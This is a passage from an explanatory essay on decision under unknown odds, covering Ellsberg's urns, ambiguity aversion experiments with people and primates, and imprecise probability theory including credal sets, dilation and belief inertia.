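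A defender of the rule can say that what you had in mind before was friendship without a party, and that an affair is still about ten times as likely as that. The party is a third possibility that takes most of the credence. This reply works here, but Steele and Stefánsson give another case. Someone wonders whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, and then it occurs to her that the film's language may be easy or difficult. She knows that the owner has simple tastes, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. She cannot treat the new distinction as a third possibility, because it applies to both thrillers and comedies. A defender can answer that she has merely started using something she already knew about the owner, but new ideas often make old information relevant, and the rule then gives the wrong answer.

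Binmore would give a new possibility a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose an agent knows that 10 of the 30 balls in an urn are red, and then realizes that the others may be black or white in any proportion. It keeps its credence of 2/3 in "not red", so the probability of drawing a white ball lies somewhere between 0 and 2/3.

### Whether risk and uncertainty differ in kind

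The AI researcher Nate Soares thinks that none of this requires a special kind of uncertainty. In his view, "Knightian uncertainty" is a name for several limitations of agents that cannot consider everything or tell exactly what their own credences are. He thinks such agents should expect to have missed the right hypothesis and put a good deal of credence on "something I haven't thought of".

*Risk and uncertainty*, an essay that takes the same side, quotes Soares's example of whether there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 70 years. Soares supposes his credence is 50%. He expects surprises he can't name, but he can ask whether the average surprise would make a cure more or less likely, and adjust. If he sees no reason to expect either, he stays at 50% but expects the figure to change a lot over the years. He will therefore put a high value on new information and may delay his decision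 as long as he can, whereas someone who is 50% confident that a coin will land heads has little to gain from waiting.

The essay argues that a sharp line between risk and uncertainty would require some probabilities that we know for certain or some that we know nothing about. It finds no examples of either. Even a die that looks fair may be slightly worn, or someone may have swapped it. A new virus is unlike any earlier one in many ways, but we can still say confidently that it is more likely to kill fewer than a million people than more than a trillion. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected hundreds of questions about supposedly unique events, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone, and found that the best forecasters were fairly well calibrated on them. The essay also quotes the philosopher Dominic Roser, who compares someone who ignores poorly founded probabilities to a pilot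 who closes her eyes because her eyesight is bad.

Roser adds that people who claim to do without probabilities usually rely on them anyway. Anyone who plans for the worst "realistic" outcome has already judged worse outcomes improbable. The same applies to French's scenarios and Savage's small worlds, since an analyst who leaves something out normally does so because it seems unlikely or unimportant.

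I find this convincing as an argument against a sharp line, and Knight would have agreed with much of it, since he thought that counting and estimating differ only in degree. It is much weaker as an argument that an agent always has a precise probability. Many different probabilities are consistent with knowing that a virus is more likely to kill fewer than a million people than more than a trillion. Tetlock's questions mostly concerned the next few years, so we can learn little from his results about the next 70. The essay also concedes that an agent can't have a probability for something it hasn't thought of, though it treats this as a separate problem.

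Soares's final argument is that an agent has to act, and so has to turn its uncertainty into a number. In one of his thought experiments, the survival of the world depends on naming a minute such that a particular Tyrannosaurus was equally likely to have been born before or after it. You would name one, but your answer, like a price in de Finetti's betting game, might be only your best move. *Should you go with your best guess?* distinguishes the odds at which someone would bet from the weights they give to possibilities before deciding, and argues that these weights can rationally be indeterminate.

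### Putting a number on model error

Soares advises agents to allow for the possibility that their model is wrong, and Ngo describes how people do this in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), an essay about why arguments over the dangers of AI go badly. Some people report what their model implies, and others adjust for flaws that they can't identify. Someone who can't imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still put its probability at 10% or 30%, because the subject is so unpredictable. When one person reports an unadjusted 90% and the listener takes it to be adjusted, they end up arguing about how well anyone can predict the future. *What's this probability you're reporting?* questions what a probability "according to my model" means and finds most interpretations problematic.

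Ngo suggests that a forecaster could report "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty". Anyone who has to act must still divide up the Z. If $z$ is the probability that the model is wrong, the probability of an event $A$ is

$$P(A) = (1-z)\,P(A \mid \text{model right}) + z\,P(A \mid \text{model wrong})$$

Suppose the model gives $A$ a probability of 0.99, and $z$ is 0.2. If $A$ has an even chance when the model is wrong, the adjusted probability is 0.89. If it has a chance of only 0.1, the adjusted probability is 0.81. The agent therefore has to estimate both $z$ and the probability of $A$ if the model is wrong, and the second estimate raises the same difficulty as the catch-all. Ngo admits that he and others often add all of Z to "false" when they think the other side has the burden of proof. He calls this unprincipled, and it is one reason he advises against reporting credences on such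 subjects.

He explains that $z$ might come from the kind of evidence behind the model, such as how long the forecaster has thought about the subject and how many successful predictions she has made. It can't come from the model's content. The number of successful predictions is surely the better guide, since people can think about something for decades and still be wrong. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff looked at historical measurements of physical constants, including the speed of light, and found that physicists had repeatedly underestimated their errors. A physicist who knows this can widen her margins of error without knowing what she has overlooked.

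She can do this because other physicists later measured the same constants more accurately. Forecasts for 70 years ahead have hardly any such record, and the estimate of $z$ depends on whether they are compared with other medical forecasts or with long-range forecasts of every kind. A rough $z$ is still better than none, because taking the model at face value means setting $z$ to 0, which is almost certainly too low. This is a reason to reject 0, but not to prefer 0.2 to 0.05 or 0.4.

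## How people and other primates choose when the odds are unknown

If an agent's choices satisfy Savage's postulates, they fit a single probability function, however little the agent knows. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that many people make but that together fit no probability function.

### Ellsberg's urns

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. Someone will draw one ball at random. You first choose between a bet on red and a bet on black. Then, for the same draw, you choose between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

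| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

The usual choices are "red" and "black or yellow". All four bets have the same prize, so an agent that maximizes expected utility simply picks the bet it thinks likelier to win. Choosing red over black therefore implies

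$$P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black})$$

and choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" implies

$$P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow})$$

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. Risk aversion can't explain this, because a risk-averse agent still prefers a better chance of the same prize.

The choices break the sure-thing principle, since the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, and that shared payment shouldn't affect the choice. It does because adding a prize on yellow changes the chance of winning the black bet from unknown to a known 2/3, and the chance of winning the red bet from known to unknown.

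Ellsberg also described two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and one with an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins the prize. If their choices revealed their probabilities, they would think red and black were each less than 50% likely in the second urn. Knight's man, who has to treat the two colours as equally likely, would not care which urn he used. Economists call the preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*.

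### Adults

In 2007 the economist Yoram Halevy looked for a link between ambiguity aversion and how people handle two-stage gambles. He used four urns. The first held equal numbers of red and black balls, and the second held an unknown mix. The third held ten balls, with the number of red ones drawn at random from 0 to 10, and the fourth was equally likely to be all red or all black. The last two are *compound lotteries*, in which one chance event determines the odds of another. Their odds are known, and averaging over the first stage gives a 1/2 chance of red in both.

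Halevy asked people what a bet on each urn was worth to them. Those who priced the compound lotteries the same as the plain urn usually priced the ambiguous urn the same too, and those who priced the ambiguous urn lower usually also priced the compound lotteries lower. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reports that he concluded that no single model accounted for everyone's behaviour.

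Ambiguity aversion is most common when people stand to win and the chance of winning is moderate. When people faced losses, adolescents and adults in one experiment were neutral on average (Li, Brannon and Huettel, 2015, *Children do not exhibit ambiguity aversion despite intact familiarity bias*), and people in other experiments preferred the ambiguous option. People can also prefer ambiguity when a gain is unlikely. For example, one urn might have ten balls of each of ten colours, and another might have the ten colours in an unknown mix. If only one colour wins the prize, many people would rather draw from the second urn even though it might not contain that colour, so they can't be choosing on the assumption that the worst case is true.

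Most urn experiments give each person only a few choices. Dembo and colleagues reanalysed a 2014 experiment in which 154 people made 50 choices each. In every round, they divided a budget among three assets whose prices changed. Each asset paid out in only one state. Participants knew that one state had a probability of 1/3 and that the other two had 2/3 between them. They could avoid ambiguity altogether by buying equal amounts of the two assets that paid out in those other states, since they would then receive the same payment in either one. A comparison group of 168 people did the same task knowing that every state had a probability of 1/3.

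Dembo and colleagues scored each participant by how closely their 50 choices fit expected utility with equal probabilities. A score of 0.9 means the choices would fit if every budget were cut by 10%. No participant with unknown odds scored a perfect 1, and only 20 of the 154 were consistent enough to fit any reasonable utility function exactly. But their scores closely resembled those of people who knew the odds, and a statistical test found no difference between the two groups.

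People may still have responded to the ambiguity. People who know the odds also depart from expected utility, mainly because they contradict themselves or choose plainly inferior options. With unknown odds, 29% of participants scored above 0.9 for expected utility. That rose to 45% under a looser standard that keeps equal probabilities but drops the rest of the theory, and to 68% under one that lets people act as if the split of the 2/3 varied from choice to choice. A looser standard always fits more people, so Dembo and colleagues also simulated participants who used equal probabilities and made random errors. Letting the split vary improved the fit more for the real participants than for the simulated ones, which suggests that many people were responding to the ambiguity.

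Individuals differed widely. One participant almost always bought nearly equal amounts of the two uncertain assets and scored 0.66 for expected utility, but 0.93 when the split could vary. Another put nearly everything into the cheapest asset, as someone indifferent to risk would, and scored 0.99 for expected utility. Allowing for ambiguity explained more than half of the departure from expected utility for 80 of the 154 participants, and less than half for the other 74. The economists who ran the original experiment could not reject expected utility for most of their subjects. An average that makes people look mildly averse to ambiguity therefore combines some who avoid it almost regardless of price with many who hardly react to it.

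### Children

Li and colleagues compared 42 children aged 8 and 9 with 40 adults aged 19 to 27. Participants saw bars divided into red and blue, and the winning colour's share of the bar was the chance of getting 12 tokens instead of 2. On some bars, a grey cover hid the middle or the whole bar, and any visible part had equal amounts of red and blue. The researchers explained that the cover could hide any mix of the two colours and checked that participants understood.

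The risky bars offered better than even odds as often as worse, so someone who treated the ambiguous bars as even chances would choose the risky bar about half the time. The children did so 51% of the time and the adults 60%. When both bars were ambiguous, adults chose the less ambiguous one 72% of the time and children 57%, which was not reliably different from chance for the children. On average, the adults would pay 5.53 tokens for a risky bar and 4.78 for an ambiguous one, while the children would pay 6.51 for a risky bar and 6.68 for an ambiguous one.

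The researchers also asked how often the winning colour would come up in 100 tries with each ambiguous bar. Adults and children both answered about 51 on average, but the adults then paid as if the odds were worse than even. De Finetti equated a credence with a betting price, but the adults' prices didn't match their stated beliefs.

The children's choices fit expected utility better than the adults' did, but Li and colleagues can't rule out that the children ignored the cover and looked only at the equal amounts of red and blue beside it. If so, the experiment would reveal little about how children feel about missing information. In an earlier study, 12- to 17-year-olds avoided ambiguity less than 30- to 50-year-olds did, which is consistent with a gradual change with age.

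### Apes and monkeys

Rosati and Hare (2011), in *Chimpanzees and bonobos distinguish between risk and ambiguity*, let 16 chimpanzees and 14 bonobos living in sanctuaries choose between a food they liked moderately well and a gamble on a food they liked very much. The apes could usually see the gamble's possible outcomes, but in some trials a lid hid them. Both species gambled less often when the lid was on, although the covered bowl offered the same 50% chance of a piece of banana as the visible gamble (Duke Today, 2010). They weren't simply afraid of the lid, because they were willing to try the covered bowl when the alternative was nothing or cucumber, which they disliked. According to a summary on cogsci.nl, the aversion had disappeared by the second session, presumably because the apes had learned that the covered bowl offered the same chance of banana.

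*Ambiguity Aversion in Rhesus Macaques* (Hayden, Heilbronner and Platt, 2010) describes an experiment in which four monkeys chose between bars much like those that Li and colleagues later used. The monkeys avoided the ambiguous bars even when this earned them less reward, and the aversion faded as they learned the odds. The experiment was meant to test explanations of ambiguity aversion that depend on language, self-justification or fear of public embarrassment. Macaques presumably have none of these, so ambiguity aversion doesn't require them, although they may strengthen it in people.

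In *Non-human primates use combined rules when deciding under ambiguity*, however, Romain, Broihanne and colleagues (2021) found that none of the six species they tested, including chimpanzees, bonobos and Tonkean macaques, avoided ambiguous choices. Each of the 30 animals received a medium-sized cracker and could exchange it for the contents of one of six cups, which held large or small crackers. Covers sometimes hid two of the cups, but the experimenter always arranged the crackers by size, so an animal could sometimes work out what the covers hid. Capuchins and bonobos ignored the covered cups, and only chimpanzees and orangutans consistently formed correct expectations about them.

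This is weaker evidence against ambiguity aversion than it looks. All the animals had gambled for food before, and they saw what was under the covers after every trial. The gamble was also generous. A large cracker was 16 times the size of a small one, and the medium cracker was four times its size. With two large crackers in view, an animal could expect at least

$$\frac{2 \times 16 + 4 \times 1}{6} = 6$$

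small crackers' worth of food from the gamble, even if both covers hid small ones, compared with 4 for keeping what it had. Romain and colleagues found high rates of gambling when at least two large crackers were visible. An animal that strongly disliked unknown odds should still have gambled in those trials.

Macaques may even seek out the unknown. Shahidi, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Freely foraging macaques value information in ambiguous terrains*, let four monkeys search a room with 81 to 108 piles of woodchips, 21 of which hid food. Each monkey had only a few sessions and no intensive training. The researchers modeled each choice of pile as depending on how near the pile was, how close it was to earlier finds, and how many unsearched piles surrounded it. The monkeys tended to stay near food they had found but kept exploring elsewhere, and the model fit their choices best when it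 gave some weight to unsearched areas. Two of the monkeys also searched rooms where the food was in scattered clusters, and this weight was higher there. A monkey that merely avoided places it had already searched might leave a similar trail, so the model doesn't prove that the animals wanted information. The experiment also didn't test ambiguity aversion, because the monkeys had no alternative with known odds.

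Some of these differences probably come from the tasks. Macaques usually seek risk in computer games. *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys* (Heilbronner and Hayden, 2013) suggests that this is because the stakes are tiny, the gambles follow one another quickly, and the animals learn the odds by experience. In *Macaques are risk-averse in a freely moving foraging task* (Eisenreich, Hayden and Zimmermann, 2019), macaques that could walk around a large enclosure stayed longer at safe feeding stations than at risky ones, but this preference reversed as food became more plentiful. If the set-up affects attitudes to known risks this much, it may also affect attitudes to unknown ones.

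Training also makes monkeys' choices harder to interpret. As *The description–experience gap* points out, nobody can tell a monkey the odds. It has to learn what a coloured bar means from the rewards that follow over many trials. Someone facing Ellsberg's urn knows they haven't been told the proportion of black balls, and gets no feedback before choosing. A monkey may instead avoid a covered bar because it has learned that more of the winning colour brings more reward, and the covered bar shows less of that colour. If the covered option keeps producing rewards, the monkey also learns how often they come, and the ambiguity becomes risk. Experiments with trained animals can therefore show that an aversion exists without language and fades with experience, but not that the animal understands which fact it is missing.

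### Explanations of ambiguity aversion

Many Bayesians think that ambiguity aversion is a mistake, and Halevy's results give them some support. Anyone could calculate the odds in his compound lotteries, so people who valued those urns less were not reacting to missing information. They may have failed to calculate the odds or disliked two-stage gambles, and they may have treated the ambiguous urn as another two-stage gamble.

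A coin provides a further argument. Suppose you may choose which colour to bet on in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. You toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If the urn holds $b$ black balls, your chance of winning is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{b}{90} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{60-b}{90} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

whatever $b$ is. You have turned unknown odds into the same odds that red offers. But once the coin has landed, you hold an ordinary bet on black or on yellow, and its odds are as unknown as before.

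Some people seem to use chance in this way. Experimenters often pay for only one of a participant's choices, picked at random, which lets participants spread their bets over the possible contents of an urn. Dembo and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which this payment method roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion, so ordinary urn experiments may underestimate the aversion.

Other evidence doesn't fit the idea that these choices are simple mistakes. Ellsberg reported that several people who knew the axioms well, including Savage himself, made the usual choices and wanted to keep them after thinking them over. In the experiment with the bars, the adults were surely better at arithmetic than the children, but it was the adults who departed from expected utility.

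A more charitable explanation is that people distrust the experimenter. An experimenter who wants to save money may put few black balls in the urn when you bet on black. But then most of the 60 balls are yellow, and "red or yellow" is the better choice in the second pair. Distrust can explain both choices only if you suspect that someone will change the contents to suit your bet. Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues (2026), in *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity*, guarded against this by having a member of the research team fill the unspecified part of each urn at random, without knowing how anyone had bet. But participants who know exactly how the random filling works can calculate the odds, which turns the ambiguous urn into a compound lottery.

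Li and colleagues suggest that people may become more suspicious as they grow up, which would explain the difference between children and adults. The adults' predictions count against this, since people who expected a trick should have predicted fewer wins than losses from the ambiguous bars. Apes and monkeys are also unlikely to suspect that someone has rigged the odds, though it is hard to know what a chimpanzee expects when a person holds a covered bowl.

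The psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed in 1995 that people avoid ambiguous bets when a comparison makes them feel ignorant. In their experiments, the aversion largely disappeared when each person priced one urn without seeing the other, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of unknown odds. Li and colleagues separately tested a related idea, that people prefer to bet on what is familiar, by asking participants to guess the last word on a random page of a book. About three quarters of the children preferred to guess from a familiar book, although they were no more likely to know the answer. Familiarity alone therefore doesn't produce ambiguity aversion. A feeling of relative ignorance might still explain it, because that feeling depends on noticing that something is missing, and the children may have paid no attention to the cover.

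Finally, avoiding unknown odds may be a reasonable response to thin evidence. Outside the laboratory, people who offer a bet often know more than the person who takes it, and they may have a reason to hide the odds. Caution would then help on average, even if it is useless in a fair experiment. The behaviour of the apes and macaques fits this explanation well, since they became less cautious with experience, and the apes accepted the covered bowl when they had little to lose. The behaviour of the foraging macaques fits too, because searching an unknown pile can help a monkey decide where to look next, whereas a bettor learns nothing useful from a single draw from Ellsberg's urn.

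The evidence on losses and unlikely gains is harder to explain this way. Someone who is cautious because she knows little should be at least as cautious when she might lose, but people generally aren't. The habit also gives her no reason to prefer red to black if she is sure the urn is fair and thinks the two colors equally likely. But she may accept only that the probability of black is between 0 and 2/3, in which case preferring a known 1/3 doesn't contradict any of her beliefs.

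## Belief as a set of probabilities

Someone who accepts only that the probability of black in Ellsberg's urn lies between 0 and 2/3 has no single credence in black. Her belief can instead take the form of a *credal set*, a set of probability functions. Hers has 61 members, one for each number of black balls from 0 to 60. Every member gives red a probability of 1/3 and gives black and yellow probabilities that add up to 2/3.

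Philosophers often picture the set as a committee whose members each have precise credences. On the standard view, which Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* adopts, the agent is definitely more confident of one thing than another only if every member is. So this woman is more confident of "black or yellow" than of red, but she is neither more nor less confident of black than of red, nor equally confident of the two.

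Her *lower probability* for a proposition is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and her *upper probability* is the largest. For black they are 0 and 2/3. The upper probability of a proposition is always 1 minus the lower probability of its negation.

These two numbers are only a summary of the set. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Walley (1999) describes someone who makes three judgements about a football match. She thinks that the home team is no more likely to win than not, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. The probability functions that fit all three judgements give a win between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. If she then learns that the team did not lose, her probability of a win is at least 1/2, because every function in the set makes a win at least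 as likely as a draw. Someone who knew only the three ranges could not rule out probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which would put a win at 2/5 after the same news.

### Buying and selling prices

De Finetti assumed that an agent who won't buy a ticket at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. The statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned this in 1961, and Peter Walley later built a full theory without it. In Walley's theory, the lower probability of A is the highest price at which the agent will buy a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which she will sell one. Between the two prices she does neither. The woman who would pay no more than 0.40 for a ticket on either side of an unknown coin has a lower probability of 0.4 for heads. Her upper probability for heads is 0.6, because buying tails at 0.40 has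 the same results as selling heads at 0.60.

No bookmaker can make a Dutch book against her. Under any member of her credal set, such as the one that gives heads a probability of 0.5, she never buys a ticket for more than its expected value or sells one for less. Her trades together therefore cannot have a negative expected value under that member, whereas trades that were certain to lose money would. As *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) explains, the argument requires only that the set have at least one member.

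Prices can avoid a certain loss and still conflict. In an example from Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, a game-show contestant called Jack can buy two prizes that depend on the colour of one ball:

| | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prize | €10,000 | €5,000 | 0 |
| Second prize | 0 | €5,000 | €9,000 |

If Jack pays €5,000 for the first prize and €5,500 for the second, he spends €10,500 and wins at most €10,000. He then cuts his offer for the second prize to €4,000 and decides not to sell it for less than €6,000. He no longer faces a certain loss. But he is still willing to buy the first prize for €5,000, and selling the second for €5,000 would leave him at least as well off whatever the colour, so he has no good reason to hold out for €6,000.

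Walley extends the word "coherent" to prices that are free of both faults. Prices are coherent exactly when some credal set produces them, with each buying price equal to the lowest expected value under any member of the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* concludes that betting arguments support credal sets almost as well as they support single credences, and from a more reasonable premise. It says "almost" because different sets can produce the same prices. For example, a set that contains only 0.4 and 0.6 for heads produces the same prices as one that also contains everything in between.

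Many writers, including Levi, fill such gaps by requiring the set to contain every weighted average of its members. This can introduce opinions that nobody holds. Suppose two experts agree that two events are unrelated, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their probability functions equally gives a probability of 1/2 to each event and 5/18 to both occurring. If the events were unrelated, the probability of both would be 1/4, so they are related under the average.

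### Why one number may not be enough

Keynes observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always gives the conclusion a more substantial basis, which he called the *weight* of the evidence. The coin tossed 1,000 times and the stranger's coin may both get a credence of 0.5, but only the tossed coin's credence has any weight. James Joyce, who also gave the accuracy argument for coherent credences, would represent belief about a coin known to be fair by 0.5 alone and belief about a wholly unknown coin by the full range from 0 to 1.

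Without symmetry between the possibilities, there is little reason to assign even a probability of 0.5. Vallinder imagines an urn of 100 marbles whose colours you know nothing about. The principle of indifference gives black a probability of 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if you divide them into the eleven basic colour terms of English. A credal set can contain both values and many others.

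Evidence can also support precise probabilities for two events without determining the probability that both occur. Suppose a builder gives each of two suppliers a 0.6 chance of being late but doesn't know whether they use the same port. The probability that both will be late could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, and choosing a number within that range means assuming something about how the delays are connected.

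Another argument for sets is that an agent may be unable to rank some propositions by probability. Keynes's walker, who sees a high barometer and black clouds, might have no preference between winning £100 if it rains and winning £100 if a fair coin lands heads. If she thought the two equally likely, raising the prize for rain to £101 would make her prefer the bet on rain. But she may reasonably remain undecided, and a credal set allows for this. If her probabilities for rain run from 0.3 to 0.7, the £101 bet on rain has an expected value between £30.30 and £70.70, while the bet on heads has an expected value of £50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses such cases to argue that indecision and indifference can lead to different behaviour.

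Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes being unable to identify one's own probability from clearly regarding several probabilities as permissible. A Bayesian might say the walker is in the first condition, with a credence that the walker can't identify. But an unknown credence can't account for people's usual two choices with Ellsberg's urn, because no single credence in black fits both. A credal set can therefore justify those choices only if it represents real indeterminacy rather than poor self-knowledge.

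Credal sets can represent some differences in the weight of evidence, but they don't supply a general measure of it. Walley tentatively suggested something like using the width of the range to measure weight. But suppose two equally reliable witnesses examine a coin, and one reports a bias towards heads while the other reports a bias towards tails. You have more evidence than before they spoke, yet your range may still be wide.

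### Keeping a single probability function

A Bayesian can represent uncertainty about the stranger's coin by a *second-order* distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible first-order probabilities. If $\mu(p)$ is the weight on each function $p$, the agent's overall credence in heads is

$$p^*(\text{heads}) = \sum_p \mu(p)\,p(\text{heads})$$

An even spread over all biases averages to 0.5. If the agent bets on that average, she values the two coins equally, so the extra level makes no difference to this choice. The participants in Halevy's experiment who paid less for compound lotteries evidently did not bet on the average. An agent could use the distribution differently, for instance by valuing a bet less when its odds are widely spread. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she would then depart from the standard theory as much as someone with a credal set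 does.

The other rival measures a credence's *resilience*, which is greater the less new evidence would move it. The 0.5 for the tested coin is more resilient than the 0.5 for the stranger's. Resilience captures much of what Keynes meant by weight, and it explains why an agent should pay more to see the stranger's coin tossed again, but it gives her no reason to prefer the tested coin for a single bet. Bayesians who regard that preference as a mistake will not count this as a flaw, so the choice between resilience and credal sets depends largely on whether ambiguity aversion can be rational.

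Defenders of a single function also have a regress argument. The philosopher Jon Williamson asks why two precise endpoints don't claim too much if one precise number does. One could move to a set of credal sets, and then to sets of those, but he thinks it better to stop at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the right level of detail depends on the purpose. Someone calculating the path of a cannonball can ignore the moon, while someone predicting tides must include the moon but can ignore Venus. This is a good answer if a credal set is a useful model of belief, but a weaker one if, as Joyce holds, the evidence determines exactly which functions belong in the set.

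### Updating and dilation

The usual way to update a credal set is to conditionalize each member separately and discard any that gave the evidence a probability of 0. Other methods exist, and *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) denies that any single operation deserves to be called "the" update. Suppose the umbrella's owner has probabilities of rain from 0.2 to 0.4. The threshold for taking the umbrella is 0.25, so some members of the set support taking it and others support leaving it at home. After a steady barometer reading, 0.2 falls to about 0.06 and 0.4 to about 0.14, so every member is below the threshold and supports leaving it.

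Sometimes, however, evidence widens the range, which is called *dilation*. The philosopher Roger White gave a well-known example in 2010. Suppose you know nothing about a proposition X, so its probability ranges from 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether X is true takes a fair coin and writes the true one of "X" and "not X" on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She paints over the original markings, so you can't tell which side is heads, and tosses the coin. If it lands with "X" facing up, you learn that it landed heads if and only if X is true.

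Let $x$ be the probability that one member of your credal set gives to X. Before you look, that member's probabilities are:

| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $x/2$ | $(1-x)/2$ |
| Tails | $x/2$ | $(1-x)/2$ |

Seeing "X" leaves the top left and bottom right cells, which add up to 1/2. Seeing "not X" leaves the other two, which also add up to 1/2. Therefore

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{``X'' is up}) = x \qquad P(\text{heads} \mid \text{``not X'' is up}) = 1-x$$

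Before you looked, every member of the set gave heads a probability of 1/2. Since $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1, your credence in heads now covers the same range, and it would have whichever face you saw.

White finds this unacceptable, because the painted face seems irrelevant to whether a fair coin landed heads. He also appeals to the principle of *Reflection*, which requires your present credences to match the ones you expect to have later. You knew you would end up with the full range, so by this principle you should have had it from the start.

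The first complaint is right only if $x$ is 1/2. Someone who is 0.9 confident of X should become 0.9 confident of heads on seeing "X". If you have no idea how likely X is, you can't tell how strongly the face counts for or against heads. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum argue that people struggle to judge what follows from learning an "if and only if", even when all their credences are precise, which may be why the result looks so strange.

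Reflection holds for each member, because the two faces are equally likely and the average of $x$ and $1-x$ is 1/2. The two states you might end up in also differ, although they have the same range for heads, so the ranges omit part of what you believe, as with the football match. Every member gives heads the same probability as X after seeing "X", and the same probability as not-X after seeing "not X". If you later discovered that X was true, you would conclude that the coin had landed heads if you had seen "X" and tails if you had seen "not X".

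These replies show that dilation is consistent, but it still has a practical drawback. Under Walley's prices, you would pay up to 0.50 for a ticket on heads before looking and nothing afterwards. If someone offers you the ticket for 0.40, you have a reason not to look until you have bought it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, roughly speaking, free information never has a negative expected value for agents with a single probability function. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think that part of this result still holds for credal sets.

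Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, also consider avoiding dilation by changing the updating rule or by forbidding the sets that dilate. Forbidding them seems too strict, since nobody could then be wholly ignorant about X while knowing that an unrelated coin was fair. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) instead adds higher levels of confidence above the credal set. Dilation can still occur at lower levels, but the highest level implies credences that effectively do not dilate, though this result depends partly on a conjecture.

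### Inertia

Complete ignorance creates a different problem, because evidence can never narrow a credal set that contains every prior. Suppose exactly one of two hypotheses is true, and the evidence is ten times as probable under the first as under the second. Updating multiplies each member's odds on the first hypothesis by ten. The odds covered every value from zero upwards before the update, so they still do afterwards, and stronger evidence would make no difference. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Removing the members that assign a probability of zero or one does not help, because the others still come arbitrarily close to those values.

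The same happens with an unknown coin. One prior in the set might carry as much weight as observing one head and 999,999 tails. After 1,000 heads in a row, its probability of another head is 1,001/1,001,000, or about 0.001. Other priors in the set take even more evidence to shift, so the range for the next toss never narrows.

Joyce accepts inertia in such cases, but Vallinder argues that it would affect almost all of our beliefs. If an agent must include every function compatible with her evidence, she must include nearly every function before she has any evidence. Little that she observes later can then narrow the range. In Vallinder's example, he knows that his friend Jakob loves spicy food, and has eaten phaal, an extremely hot curry, with him a few times in the past year. A credence of 0.001 that Jakob will eat phaal tonight seems too low, and 0.9 seems too high. Yet some priors lead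 to each of these numbers, and an agent who relies only on evidence has no grounds for excluding those priors.

Inertia did not trouble Walley. He thought that complete ignorance was a trivial state from which nothing useful should follow, and that an agent whose set of probabilities was close to it could still learn well enough. For example, she might admit only priors that carry the weight of two tosses, split in any proportion between heads and tails. Her probabilities of heads then initially range between 0 and 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, they range from 500/1,002 to 502/1,002, or about 0.499 to 0.501. This gives the contrast Joyce wanted between the stranger's coin and the tested one. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, also argues that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise credences.

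But the agent had no evidence for the figure of two tosses. If she had chosen 100, the same data would have left her with a range from 0.45 to 0.55. Vallinder concludes that the choice of a starting set is largely subjective, which removes much of the advantage over subjective Bayesians, whom Joyce criticizes for going beyond the evidence. This seems right, though a credal set still commits the agent to less than a single prior does. The difference matters mainly while data are scarce, because most reasonable priors will also agree after 1,000 tosses.

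The agent could instead discard members of the set that predict badly. The stubborn prior gave 1,000 heads in a row a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, and a statistician would have abandoned it long before the last toss. But the agent would need a cut-off, which is another choice the evidence doesn't determine, and she would no longer be learning by conditionalization alone.

### Are sets less accurate?

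The accuracy argument for coherent credences relies on strictly proper scores, such as the Brier score. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no score that measures accuracy with a single number can be strictly proper for credal sets.

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, gives a simpler argument with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0.05 to 0.95. Joyce holds that a credence of exactly 0.5 would be irresponsible here, and that the agent's credal set should cover the whole range. Schoenfield measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 and makes three assumptions:

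- Complete confidence in the truth scores 1, and complete confidence in a falsehood scores 0.
- A small change in a single credence makes only a small change in its score.
- No alternative dominates a credal set or a single coherent credence in accuracy.

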